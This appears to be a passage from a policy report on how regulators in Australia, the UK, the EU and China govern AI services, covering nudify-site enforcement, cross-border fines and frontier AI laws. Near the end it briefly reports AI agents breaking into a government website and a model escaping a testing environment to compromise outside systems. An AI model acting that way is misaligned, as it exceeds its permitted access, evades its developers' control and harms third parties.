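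In principle, another country could keep the procedure and replace the list of risks, since a test account works equally well for finding self-harm advice or political dissent. But Chinese officials do not publish their tests or their reasons for withholding approval. A company that depends on officials' goodwill to launch will tend to block more than the law requires, and users cannot see what it removed. A democratic version would need at least published tests and a right of appeal.

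Approval also has less effect once people can download a model. China Media Project points out that weekly keyword updates work only while a model is connected to the internet, so a copy on someone's computer can miss them. To address this on phones and other devices, the 2025 standard requires a built-in keyword filter that updates whenever the device goes online, but this works only for products the manufacturer controls.

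## Has enforcement changed what AI companies do?

Regulators in Australia and the UK have made several AI services add safeguards or leave the country, often within weeks of the first formal step. Most were nudify services. It is much harder to say whether people now make fewer fake sexual images, because the regulators mostly report what the companies did.

### Seven nudify services in Australia

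On 2 September 2025, eSafety issued a formal warning to a UK-based company that ran two of the world's most visited nudify sites, according to eSafety's *LOG 187 Document Set* (2026), a collection of briefings for a Senate hearing. Australian schoolchildren had used both sites to make sexual images of their classmates. When it announced the warning, eSafety said the sites offered to undress "any girl" and had a "schoolgirl" option. eSafety found that the company had breached the 2024 standard by lacking safeguards against child sexual exploitation material.

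Under the standard, eSafety could have asked a court for a penalty straight away, but the warning led the company to withdraw three services from Australia in November. eSafety said the three services together had received about 100,000 Australian visits a month. That figure is approximate, since eSafety had given the same number for two services in September.

The withdrawal was temporary. By May 2026 all three services were back under a new owner and had added age checks, as eSafety (2026) mentioned when it announced its next case.

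That case concerned a provider based in Argentina. eSafety contacted the company soon after the 2025 codes took effect in March but received no reply. It then issued a direction to comply, a formal order that gave the company 14 days to obey the code. Digital Policy Alert's *eSafety Commissioner issued direction to Argentina-based AI nudify service* dates the direction to 20 May. The direction was eSafety's first enforcement of these codes.

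The service and two associated ones then closed to Australians. MLex's *Three 'nudifying' AI services forced to withdraw from Australia, watchdog says* (2026) reported that eSafety announced this on 26 June. The landing pages stayed up with their content blurred, but nobody in Australia could log in. eSafety's *Another three ‘nudifying’ services go dark in Australia as regulatory pressure mounts* reported that the services said they would remain offline until they had age checks.

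By then eSafety had issued a second direction, to another nudify provider. *Notice Directing Compliance with Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code* (Inman Grant, 2026) was dated 16 June and gave the provider 30 days to comply. The provider promised to meet that deadline. eSafety could therefore say that the seven most widely used nudify services in Australia had all withdrawn or taken steps to comply. Three had returned with age checks, three were offline, and one had only promised to comply.

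The 2026 cases rested on simpler evidence than the first one. Both directions list the same two breaches, which eSafety's *Direction to comply* (2026) describes as failing to check ages before letting people generate pornography and before letting them view it. An investigator can usually confirm this by visiting the site. Showing that a site lacks adequate safeguards against child abuse images requires evidence of what the site can produce, which is hard to gather legally.

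An age check does not stop an adult such as the man in the worked example, so his colleague is safer if a nudify service leaves Australia than if it stays and obeys the codes.

### One fine paid, one case open

Ofcom opened an investigation into Undress.cc, a nudify site run by Itai Tech Ltd, on 9 May 2025. The company blocked UK users shortly afterwards but ignored a request for information that Ofcom sent in June. It answered only after Ofcom issued a provisional decision on 17 September. On 20 November Ofcom fined it £50,000 for lacking age checks and £5,000 for the late reply.

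Ofcom (2025) said it took the UK block into account when setting the larger fine. Ofcom's *Investigation whether Itai Tech Ltd has failed to comply* (2025) records that the company paid and that the case closed on 15 January 2026. Ofcom made no finding on whether the site complied after the block, and said it would keep monitoring.

Few of the companies fined by Ofcom have paid. In *Online Safety Act* (2026), a letter to a House of Lords committee, Ofcom's head of online safety, Griffiths, wrote that Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers by 6 October 2026, worth more than £7 million in total. Only two providers had paid, for a combined £135,000, less than 2% of the total. Itai Tech was evidently one of them. The remaining £80,000 matches a fine in Ofcom's *Investigation into whether First Time Videos LLC has failed to comply* (2025). First Time Videos, a pornography company, had also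 blocked UK users.

Ofcom opened its investigation into Novi, whose companion chatbot runs on Joi.com, on the day it closed the Undress.cc case. Ofcom's *Investigation into Novi Ltd's compliance* (2026) says Novi may not have had effective age checks to keep children from pornography, and may not have kept a written assessment of whether children were likely to use the site.

Ofcom is using a different part of the Act than it used against Undress.cc. The age-check duty in the Novi case applies to user-to-user services, so Ofcom appears to regard at least some of the pornography on Joi.com as content that users generate or share. If Novi disputes that, the case could take longer than one about a site that publishes its own pornography.

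Ofcom's case page still listed the Novi investigation as open in June 2026, five months after it began, with no provisional decision. Ofcom had reached a provisional decision in the Undress.cc case in a little over four months. The Novi case also looks simpler than the one against X, which opened the same week. Katten's *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two, lists seven sections of the Act at issue for X and two for Novi.

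### Who leaves and who stays

The table gives the main cases, including those from earlier sections. Times run from the regulator's first known formal step.

| Company | Type | Regulator | Power used | Time to outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK-based provider | Nudify service | eSafety | Formal warning | Under 3 months | Three services withdrawn, later back with age checks |
| Argentina-based provider | Nudify service | eSafety | Direction to comply | 5 weeks | Three services withdrawn until they have age checks |
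| Unnamed provider | Nudify service | eSafety | Direction to comply | 10 days | Promise to comply by mid-July 2026 |
| Itai Tech (Undress.cc) | Nudify service | Ofcom | Investigation and fine | 6 months to the fine | UK users blocked; £55,000 paid |
| Novi (Joi.com) | AI companion | Ofcom | Investigation | None after 5 months | Nothing by June 2026 |
| Character.AI, Chai, Nomi | AI companions | eSafety | Transparency notices | 2 weeks to 5 months | Safeguards or limits on access, partly for other reasons |
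| Chub AI | AI companion | eSafety | Transparency notice | Left 15 days before the notice | Access withdrawn |
| Hugging Face | Model host | eSafety | Talks under the 2024 standard | Start date unknown | New terms for uploaders |
| X (Grok) | Platform with a built-in AI tool | Ofcom | Investigation | Under 2 weeks to product changes | Image editing restricted; no provisional decision after nearly 11 months |
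| X (Grok) | Platform with a built-in AI tool | European Commission | Investigation | None after 10 months | Nothing yet |

As one might expect, the small, single-purpose services mostly withdrew, while the larger companies stayed and made changes. Three of the four nudify providers blocked users from a whole country, and the fourth promised age checks. X, Character.AI and Hugging Face each changed a feature or their terms.

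Whether a company complies or withdraws probably depends less on its size than on the cost of complying compared with what a country's users are worth. Nomi had seven employees and stayed in Australia, while Civitai, one of the best-known model hosts, blocked the UK. Nomi could add a hidden instruction to its companions in an afternoon. A nudify site has to ask for proof of age from customers who have good reason to stay anonymous, and many of them will leave. The new owner of the three relaunched services presumably decided that the remaining Australian customers justified the cost of complying.

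Nudify providers withdrew under little pressure. eSafety warned that it could seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million but did not report that any nudify provider had paid one, and Itai Tech blocked the UK months before Ofcom fined it. A nudify provider that leaves one country can keep operating elsewhere, so leaving is an easy way to end a dispute with a regulator.

Larger companies have more to lose by leaving a market, but their concessions can be hard to assess. In 2025 Ofcom reviewed 104 risk assessments from a range of services and told 11 platforms that it had serious concerns. All 11 sent revisions or further information. Ofcom reported that Snapchat's first revision still understated the likelihood of illegal content, and that the company raised its risk ratings across the board only after hearing that it might face enforcement action. The higher ratings oblige Snapchat to adopt more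 safety measures. As of January 2026, Ofcom had yet to see how well those measures worked, so its main achievement at that point was an improved risk assessment.

The table probably overstates the regulators' success, because they are more likely to announce a withdrawal than a letter that nobody answered. eSafety also withholds the names of nudify services to avoid advertising them, which is sensible but prevents outside researchers from checking whether a block still works or where the traffic went. No completed case in the table concerns an assistant that a frontier developer offers under its own name, although most children who use chatbots use those assistants.

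### Do investigations move fast enough?

Companies that changed their products generally did so well before a final decision. Undress.cc blocked UK users soon after Ofcom opened its investigation, and the fine came about six months later. X restricted Grok in the first half of January 2026 and was still waiting for a provisional decision in December. In these cases, the final decision matters mainly as a punishment and a precedent for other companies.

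A slow investigation does more damage when the company waits for the result before changing anything, because children can still use the service and the company keeps the income. The decision may also be out of date when it arrives. The first three Australian nudify services withdrew, changed hands and relaunched in less time than Ofcom took to fine Undress.cc. A regulator that had spent those months building a case would have ended up with evidence about a previous owner and an older version of the product.

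eSafety's directions were quicker because the codes gave it a narrow question and a short deadline. Either the site checked ages or it did not. Ofcom asked the same question about Undress.cc, but its procedure includes a provisional decision, 20 working days for the company to respond, and then a final decision. These steps protect companies from mistakes, and they matter more when a fine can reach 10% of worldwide revenue.

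Ofcom can seek an interim court order against a site in an emergency, but this is not much faster. It must show that the provider is probably breaking the law and that the harm is too serious to wait for the full investigation. Griffiths wrote that this takes about as much evidence as a full order. He suggested that the Lords committee consider lowering the threshold and letting Ofcom require providers to act in urgent cases without going to court first. With that power, Ofcom might have ordered X in January to switch off Grok's image editing for a few weeks while it investigated.

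Even with such a power, Ofcom would act only after people had begun misusing a product. Katten reports a common complaint that regulation that only addresses harm after it occurs "will always lag behind the technology".

### Where do the users go?

A company normally blocks a country by refusing connections from its IP addresses, the numbers that show roughly where a device is. After the fine, BBC News' *Deepfake 'nudify' site fined £55,000 over lack of age checks* reported that the site could not be reached from a UK IP address. But a British user can get round such a block with a VPN, which makes them appear to be in another country. Ofcom (2025) keeps sites that have blocked the UK on a watchlist, so it can detect a site that quietly lifts its block, but it can't detect British users who reach the site through a VPN.

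Users can also switch to another service. When eSafety acted against the Argentina-based provider in May 2026, it said Australian traffic to the service had risen sharply over the previous six months, to nearly 40,000 visits in March. The rise began around the time the first three services withdrew, so their users may have moved to it. But interest in nudify tools was already growing, and the publicity about Grok in January may have added to it.

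Even if all 40,000 visits came from people who had used the withdrawn services, they would equal only 40% of the 100,000 visits those services had received each month. Some of the remaining users may have given up, while others may have found different sites, used a VPN or downloaded a model. eSafety gave no total for visits to all nudify services before and after the withdrawal, so its figures cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

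Pornography sites offer a rough comparison. In November 2025, Ofcom opened investigations into five providers that run 20 sites. It chose them partly because some had gained significant traffic since age checks became compulsory that summer. Some people evidently switched to sites that did not check ages. Ofcom did not say how many stopped visiting pornography sites altogether, and people's use of ordinary pornography may not predict how hard they will look for a tool that makes fake nude images of a classmate.

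A blocked service can also reappear at another address with the same content and branding. In the letter, Griffiths asks for the law to state clearly that Ofcom can get "dynamic orders", which would extend a court's block to these mirror sites without another hearing. Itai Tech and the Australian nudify providers chose to withdraw, so they had less reason to set up mirrors than the operator of a site blocked by a court.

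Reports of harm are also inconclusive. eSafety received 55 reports about digitally altered intimate images in the second half of 2025, up from 25 in the same months of 2024. The increase does not show that enforcement failed, because the first three services were available for most of the 2025 period, and such small numbers can rise because more victims have heard of eSafety. The figures for 2026 would be a fairer test, though the return of the three services would make them harder to interpret.

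### Is friction worth the effort?

Inman Grant accepts that age checks are "by no means a silver bullet", but argues that regulators should keep making nudify tools harder to reach and harder to profit from. One objection is that users will move to other services. These may even be worse, because the companies most willing to answer a regulator are the first to leave, and users are left with those that ignore its letters.

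Both arguments are right about some users. In the Australian school cases, pupils used free websites to make pictures of their classmates. A thirteen-year-old who acts on an impulse may well give up if the site no longer opens, and even a day's delay could prevent some of these images. An adult who makes them regularly has more reason to learn a workaround, and needs to learn it only once. Since eSafety's cases began with schoolchildren, its approach seems worthwhile even if most adult users find a substitute.

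Cutting off a service's income could achieve more, because it would affect the service in every country. When eSafety issued its first warning, it cited an expert assessment that nudify services were making tens of millions of dollars worldwide. In the UK, a court can order payment companies to stop serving a site, but only while the site is breaking the law. A nudify provider that blocks UK users is no longer breaking it, and Griffiths explained that an unpaid fine is not enough on its own to justify an order. The provider can therefore keep its payment services and its foreign customers. Griffiths asked for a power to seek orders when a provider has blocked UK users or has not paid a fine.

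Companies can also act without a court. Pressure from payment companies led Civitai to remove models of real people for users everywhere, which none of the country blocks in the table could do. A hosting company or sign-in provider could have a similar effect by dropping a nudify site as a customer. The site would look for a replacement, but it would lose time and some users with each move. In June 2026, eSafety said it was examining whether app stores and search engines were meeting their duties on nudify tools.

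Until recently, eSafety had no quick way to remove a service that refused to cooperate. According to its Senate briefing, it cannot ban a service. It can ask the Federal Court to make one unavailable to Australians, but only if the service poses a significant risk to community safety and has twice broken a rule that carries a civil penalty.

A faster power took effect under the Digital Duty of Care law in December 2026. eSafety can now order the removal or blocking of nudify apps and websites, according to Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties*. The power covers tools based on their main purpose or use, regardless of who can log in. eSafety could therefore probably use it against the three relaunched services even though they now check ages. This would protect adults whom the codes leave exposed.

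## How far can a national regulator reach companies abroad?

A national regulator can usually apply its law to a foreign company that serves local users. It has much less control over what the company shows people elsewhere, and it may never collect a fine if the company keeps no money or staff in the country. Arguments about jurisdiction often merge three separate questions:

- Does the law claim to apply to the company?
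- Can an order bind what the company does outside the country?
- Can anyone make the company pay?

Ofcom says that UK law applies to the American message board 4chan and has fined it more than £500,000. But 4chan refuses to pay and has no known assets in Britain.

### When does the law claim to apply?

All three Western systems base jurisdiction on a link to local users, whether or not the company has a local office. Australia's Online Safety Act covers "acts, omissions, matters and things outside Australia", and eSafety can send a removal notice to a foreign service if people in Australia can access the material.

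The UK Act applies to a foreign user-to-user or search service that has "links with the United Kingdom". One of the following is enough:

1. It has a significant number of UK users.
2. The UK is one of its target markets.
3. People in the UK can use it, and there are reasonable grounds to believe that its content poses a material risk of significant harm to them.

Only the first two apply to publishers of pornography. The Act does not say how many users are "significant", but 4chan's own publicity helped Ofcom on this point. Reason's *4chan & Kiwi Farms Can't Sue U.K. Internet Regulator in American Court* (2026) reports that the site claimed more than 20 million visitors a month and told advertisers that over 7% of its users were British, its second-largest audience after Americans. That comes to about 1.4 million people.

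The EU's DSA covers services offered to people in the EU, wherever the provider is based, if the provider has a substantial connection to the EU. A provider can have this connection because it has many users relative to a member state's population or because it targets a member state, for instance by using its currency. A provider with no establishment in the EU must appoint a legal representative there. Regulators can send orders to the representative and hold it liable if the provider breaks the law.

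The UK Act does not require companies abroad to appoint a local representative, and 4chan has made use of that. According to Mondaq's *Dear Ofcom your case is legally void*, 4chan argued that Ofcom's demands had no legal effect in America because Ofcom had emailed them instead of using the US-UK treaty on legal assistance. A representative in London would have given Ofcom an undisputed address, though a company determined to ignore the law could also refuse to appoint one.

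### The video that X hid only in Australia

On 15 April 2024 an attacker stabbed a bishop who was giving a sermon in a Sydney church. A video of the attack spread online, and eSafety ordered X to remove 65 posts containing it. X agreed to geo-block the posts, which meant hiding them from users who appeared to be in Australia. Australians with a VPN could still watch the video, so eSafety asked the Federal Court to make X hide the posts from users worldwide.

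In *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp* (2024), Justice Kennett of the Federal Court of Australia granted a temporary order on 22 April but refused to extend it on 13 May, although part of his reasoning went against X. The Act defines removal as making material inaccessible to "end-users in Australia", which he held covers everyone physically in the country, including people using VPNs. X had therefore not fully removed the video by blocking only Australian IP addresses.

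However, a removal notice requires only "all reasonable steps". Requiring X to hide the posts worldwide would have let eSafety decide what people in every other country could see on the platform. That would have conflicted with the comity of nations, the principle that one state should not regulate matters that properly belong to another. Courts presume that Parliament respects this principle unless the legislation clearly says otherwise. The judge decided that the Act's general words about conduct outside Australia were not clear enough.

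The judge would have refused the order even without that argument. Both sides' experts on American law agreed that a US court would not enforce it, and he thought that courts should hesitate to make orders they cannot enforce. People could also find the video on other platforms.

The ruling has limits as a precedent. The judge had a weekend to decide and was considering only whether to keep a temporary order in place. eSafety dropped the case on 5 June 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued deniance of extension of the interim injunction by Federal Court*, so no court gave a final ruling. The video was also lawful in many countries. A worldwide order against child abuse images, which are illegal almost everywhere, would cause much less conflict between states, and a court might find it reasonable.

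The ruling restricts what a regulator can compel, so a company can still choose to apply one country's standard to all its users. The judge did not suggest that removing the posts everywhere would have been wrong. Other platforms had done so voluntarily, and X would not have broken any American law by doing the same.

### 4chan and Kiwi Farms sue Ofcom

4chan and another American forum, Kiwi Farms, sued Ofcom in a federal court in Washington in August 2025. They said that they had no operations outside the United States and that Ofcom's demands violated their constitutional rights, including freedom of speech. They asked the court to stop Ofcom from applying the UK Act to them.

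Meanwhile, Ofcom continued its case against 4chan. *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act* (Curcio, 2026) lists the fines. In October 2025, Ofcom fined 4chan £20,000 for not providing information it had demanded, and daily penalties later added £6,000. In March 2026, it fined 4chan another £520,000, including £450,000 for failing to use age checks to keep children from pornography. The rest concerned 4chan's risk assessment and terms of service.

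On 15 September 2026, Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the lawsuit. American law generally protects foreign governments and their agencies from lawsuits in US courts, and he ruled that this immunity covered Ofcom. The forums argued that an exception for commercial activity applied, but he found that Ofcom was regulating, which private businesses do not ordinarily do. He did not decide whether the fines violated the Constitution.

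Ofcom won the case, but the opinion left doubt about whether it could collect its fines in the United States. The judge wrote that the forums had tried to use American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield". The forums could still turn to those courts for protection if Ofcom tried to collect the fines there.

### Why are foreign fines hard to collect in the United States?

Ofcom can ask a British court to help it recover an unpaid fine from a company with a British bank account. If all the company's assets are in the United States, Ofcom needs an American court to recognise the debt, and it faces two main obstacles.

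One limit is that American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the US Constitution. In a 1995 case that Judge Contreras cited, a court refused to enforce a British libel judgment because it conflicted with the First Amendment, which protects free speech.

Under a long-standing rule, courts also do not have to enforce another country's penalties. The rule does not cover private debts, so an American court will often help a British customer collect damages won against an American supplier. A fine paid to a government counts as a penalty because it punishes the company on that government's behalf. Many US states have adopted a model law on foreign money judgments that expressly excludes fines.

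Preston Byrne, 4chan's lawyer, is confident that the constitutional argument would succeed. In *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (2026), he also emphasises that the judge raised the rule on penalties though neither side had argued it. But the judge's remarks were not necessary to the decision, so they do not bind another court. The constitutional argument also looks weaker against the largest fine than Byrne suggests, because in 2025 the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornography sites to check users' ages. The rule on penalties is probably the greater obstacle for Ofcom, since it applies whatever the fine was for.

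Most of Ofcom's fines were still unpaid on 20 October 2026, when its chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told a parliamentary committee that if foreign courts got in the way, Ofcom might have to accept that "we won't be able to recover that money". *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) relays a political website's account of her evidence, according to which four of the fined sites had blocked UK users and three were still running unchanged. Those three are the clearest failures. A site that leaves the UK without paying has still done much of what Ofcom wanted, since British children can no longer reach it without a VPN.

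Few American companies have refused Ofcom's demands as 4chan did. Byrne says Ofcom has sent demands to about 200 American platforms and only four, all his clients, refused. He presumably counts only open refusals, and some of the others may have given inadequate answers or left the UK. But Byrne opposes Ofcom, so he has no reason to exaggerate its success.

Large platforms tend to contest a regulator's demands in the courts of its country. Meta, X and TikTok challenged Ofcom's demands for data about their content moderation and lost because they failed to show that the demands were a disproportionate burden, according to Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands*. X Corp ended its Australian dispute over a transparency notice by agreeing to a penalty. These companies sell advertising to British and Australian businesses, so they have income to protect in both countries.

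### Blocking a service that will not pay

A regulator that cannot reach a foreign company can often act against the domestic companies that the foreign company relies on. Under the UK Act, Ofcom can seek court orders, called business disruption measures, that cover payment companies, advertisers, broadband providers, search engines and app stores. These orders don't need an American court's approval because they bind companies that do business in Britain.

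Ofcom has said the law "sets a high bar" for blocking a site, and that a block could affect freedom of expression. Blocking 4chan, for example, would cut off lawful discussion among its British visitors. Byrne accepts that the UK has a sovereign right to block the site and says his client has "already priced that in". A threat to block is therefore weak against a company that earns little from British users, though a block would still keep many children out.

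Blocking X would have been a far bigger step. In January 2026 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, promised Ofcom the government's full support if it chose to block X over Grok's sexualised images. Elon Musk called the British government "fascist". *U.K. investigation into X over allegedly illegal deepfakes* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Nick Anstead of the London School of Economics, who expected a wider argument about free speech to obscure the reason for any ban.

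Indonesia and Malaysia acted much faster, without waiting for a court order. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia followed a day later. The restrictions were aimed at Grok, although some reports, including Nolan's, describe X itself as blocked. Malaysia restored access on 23 January, after X had added safeguards. Indonesia restored it conditionally on 1 February, after X wrote to the country's communications ministry describing measures against misuse, and officials kept the option of blocking Grok again.

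One block lasted about two weeks and the other about three, and both governments got assurances from X in that time. The effect of the blocks themselves is hard to judge. X announced its main restrictions in mid-January, when Ofcom and other regulators were also pressing it to act, and its promises to Indonesia may largely have repeated what it was already doing.

The Grok blocks also show that a broadband provider can block the address of a standalone chatbot but cannot block one account on X without blocking the rest of X. A government that wants to stop an AI tool built into a social network must either get the network to cooperate or block the whole network.

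### American resistance

The US government has opposed foreign online safety laws with tariff threats, entry bans and lobbying. In August 2025 President Trump threatened to impose extra tariffs on countries with digital taxes or laws on digital services, and to limit their access to American chips. In December his administration barred five Europeans from entering the country, accusing them of pressing technology firms to censor Americans. One was Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, the group that later estimated how many sexualised images Grok had posted. The State Department also told some embassies in Europe to lobby against parts of the DSA.

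Members of Congress have introduced resolutions against foreign censorship. In November 2025 Jim Jordan, the Republican chair of the House Judiciary Committee, asked eSafety Commissioner Inman Grant to testify about her attempts to have content removed worldwide.

Two bills in Congress, the GRANITE Act and the HOMEFRONT Act, would go further. By October 2026 the GRANITE Act was before both the House and the Senate, and legislators in Wyoming had introduced a state version. According to Byrne, who campaigns for the GRANITE Act, either federal bill would remove foreign regulators' immunity and let Americans sue them. 4chan lost its case because of that immunity. An American judgment against Ofcom might be as hard to collect in Britain as Ofcom's fines are in America, but the risk of a lawsuit could make a small regulator hesitate to write to an American company.

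Critics also accuse regulators of singling out American companies. Techdirt's *When Trolls Take On Tyrants* reports the forums' complaint that Ofcom's first four social media enforcement targets were all American. Four cases are too few to show discrimination, particularly when many of the world's largest and most controversial platforms are American.

American resistance is weaker when the subject is abuse images. After a meeting in Washington in January 2026, the British minister David Lammy said that Vice President JD Vance, a frequent critic of European online safety laws, agreed that sexualised deepfakes were "entirely unacceptable". The United States has its own takedown law for such images. A federal judge has also restrained the administration by temporarily blocking a State Department policy against "censorship", finding that it had probably targeted people unlawfully for their views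 and their work on content moderation, according to Law360's *DC Judge Stays State Dept. 'Censorship' Policy*.

Regulators reply that they protect only people in their own countries. When Ofcom opened its case against X, it said that platforms must protect people in the UK "from content that's illegal in the U.K." This reply is convincing when a company can comply by changing what British users see. It was less convincing in 2024, when Australia's regulator, eSafety, wanted X to hide a video from everyone in the world. Australia's courts held eSafety to protecting people in Australia, and it now benefits from being able to cite that limit.

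### What can regulators do together?

Regulators are signing more agreements with one another. eSafety, Ofcom and the European Commission agreed in November 2025 to work together on child safety, and their technical group on age assurance first met on 3 February 2026 (Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission, Australia's eSafety Commissioner, and UK's Ofcom held first meeting*). At that meeting, eSafety reported on how it was enforcing Australia's minimum age for social media. On 23 November 2026, Ofcom and eSafety announced their own partnership as the UK prepared to introduce similar restrictions for under-16s (Ofcom's *UK and Australia join forces to better protect citizens online* (2026)).

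eSafety's agreement with Ireland may be its most useful one for AI, because Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán helps to supervise ChatGPT under the DSA. The Irish regulator will therefore deal regularly with a frontier developer that eSafety also wants to question. The agreement covers research, joint workshops and support for enforcement within each regulator's mandate, according to eSafety's *Australia and Ireland deepen international cooperation on online harms*.

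Regulators can save a lot of work by cooperating. If eSafety finds that a nudify service has changed its name or owner, it can tell Ofcom, which can then check whether the service is available in Britain. But each regulator still has to prove a breach of its own law, and a memorandum between two agencies cannot give a court the power to collect a foreign fine.

Joint demands might have more effect than joint investigations. In October 2026 Australia's communications minister, Anika Wells, called for a coalition of governments because she thought only joint action could deal with such powerful companies, according to The Straits Times' *Australia seeks global alliance to fight Big Tech on child harms* (2026). A chatbot provider might give up the Australian market to avoid a costly safeguard, but giving up Australia, the UK and the EU together would be much harder. A coalition would also make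 it harder for the United States to threaten one country at a time.

### Which AI companies are within reach?

For AI companies, as for social networks, a regulator's reach depends heavily on what the company has in the country.

| Company | Does the law claim to apply? | What could pay a fine? | Other ways to apply pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer with local offices and subscribers | Yes, to the services that the law covers | Bank accounts, property and customers' payments | Loss of business customers |
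| Foreign companion app with no local office | Yes, if it has enough local users and fits a regulated category | Perhaps income collected through an app store | Removal from app stores |
| Anonymous nudify site | Usually | Nothing that a regulator can find | Blocking and pressure on payment companies |
| Foreign developer that publishes weights and runs no service | Mostly no | Little reason to ask, since it has few duties | Requests to the model host |

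OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have offices in London and sell subscriptions in Britain. If they refused to pay a large Ofcom fine, as 4chan has, Ofcom could pursue their money and property in the country. Moving assets to another company in the same group might not help, since the UK Act sometimes lets Ofcom hold related companies jointly liable. Business customers add to the pressure to comply, because a bank or hospital will be reluctant to rely on a supplier that openly defies a regulator.

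An anonymous nudify site has none of these ties. A regulator may not know whom to fine, although several nudify providers have left Australia without being made to pay. A foreign developer of a free chatbot falls between these cases. It may have millions of British users but no British income, so a fine would be hard to collect. However, it would lose those users if Ofcom had the chatbot blocked.

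### A local filter or a global model

The Australian ruling on the stabbing video matters for AI because only some safeguards are easy to limit to one country. A provider can filter prompts and replies for users in one country, much as X geo-blocked the 65 posts. It can also give the chatbot different instructions there. But the same model usually answers everyone, so retraining it to refuse a request changes the answer in every country. A developer could keep a separate version for Australia, but it would have to test and update that version too.

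Suppose eSafety ordered a developer to retrain a model that writes detailed instructions for self-harm. If the developer ran only one version, the order would also affect what Americans could get from it. A court that followed Justice Kennett's reasoning would probably ask whether a filter for Australian users would be enough. The 2024 standard largely avoids this conflict because it lets a provider adjust its model or add other safeguards.

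A filter that operates only in Australia does not benefit users abroad, and Australians can avoid it with a VPN. For material that is illegal almost everywhere, a developer may therefore prefer to change the model itself, and American officials would have little reason to object. They would have more reason to object if a foreign rule on political speech changed the answers that Americans received.

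When X restricted Grok in January 2026, it said that its limits on editing pictures of real people applied to all users, but it blocked the generation of similar images only in places where they were illegal.

Open-weight models do not allow this kind of local control. A host can refuse downloads from one country, but once someone has the file, it behaves the same way everywhere. Chinese developers have already exported some of their government's rules in this way. Models trained to satisfy the Cyberspace Administration can avoid questions about Tiananmen Square even when a user in another country, whom Chinese law does not cover, runs them on a home computer.

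## What do these cases teach about governing frontier developers?

Online safety regulators have shown that they can change services the public uses. But a frontier developer's riskiest model may be one that only its own staff can use. Since 2024 the EU, California and New York have adopted laws aimed at developers, which apply mainly based on how much computing power a company used to train its model. These laws cover some risks before release, but none would clearly have required OpenAI to tell Australia that one of its agents had broken into a government website in June 2026.

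### Three laws for frontier developers

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to have this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission can also designate smaller models on other grounds, including how many users they have. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed or will pass the threshold.

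California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of the duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), these large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk". The term means a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime without human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

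| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, keep it secure, report serious incidents | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days | The same, but report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Who enforces it | European Commission | State attorney general | State attorney general and a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
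| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Status in December 2026 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The two American laws are similar because New York rewrote its own. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an earlier version in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) recounts. The legislature then aligned the law with California's. The two states now require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

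Both laws face opposition from the federal government. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they think obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but a court or Congress could set these laws aside.

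### How they differ from online safety law

| | Online safety law | Frontier AI law |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A service that local users can reach, with extra EU duties above 45 million users | Training compute, plus revenue in the US |
| Timing | Mostly after release, except in China | Before release and afterwards |
| Type of harm | Mainly illegal content and harm to children | Mainly large-scale harm, such as weapons and loss of control |
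| Information powers | Compulsory questions; in the UK, watching a test remotely | In the US, mainly reports that developers write; in the EU, the regulator can test the model itself |
| Maximum fine | 10% of worldwide revenue in the UK, 6% in the EU, A$49.5 million under Australia's current codes | 3% of worldwide turnover in the EU, $1–3 million in the US |
| A model used only inside the company | Not covered | Partly covered |

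The fines are not proportionate to the harms. A large developer that hides a critical incident from New York risks $1 million for a first violation, at most 0.2% of its annual revenue, while a pornography site with weak age checks in the UK risks a far larger share of its revenue. American legislators seem to have relied more on publicity than on punishment. Publicity may work on a company that sells to banks and hospitals, but it would probably have less effect on a developer with few such customers.

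The EU has the strongest information powers in the table. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents, examine a model through its programming interface or source code, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. No Western online safety regulator has equivalent powers over a model its developer has not yet built into a service.

### A model with no users

Online safety laws apply to services, and a model that only its developer's employees use is not a service to the public. The UK Act expressly exempts services that a business uses internally. In the EU, the Digital Services Act counts users who can reach a platform or search engine, so an internal model would not add to a company's user count. China's filing rules also exclude models that are not offered to the public.

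A model used only inside the company that developed it can still affect outsiders if it has access to the internet. Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access* describes an incident, reported by OpenAI on 21 July 2026, in which one of OpenAI's models broke out of a closed testing environment, got onto the internet and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face.

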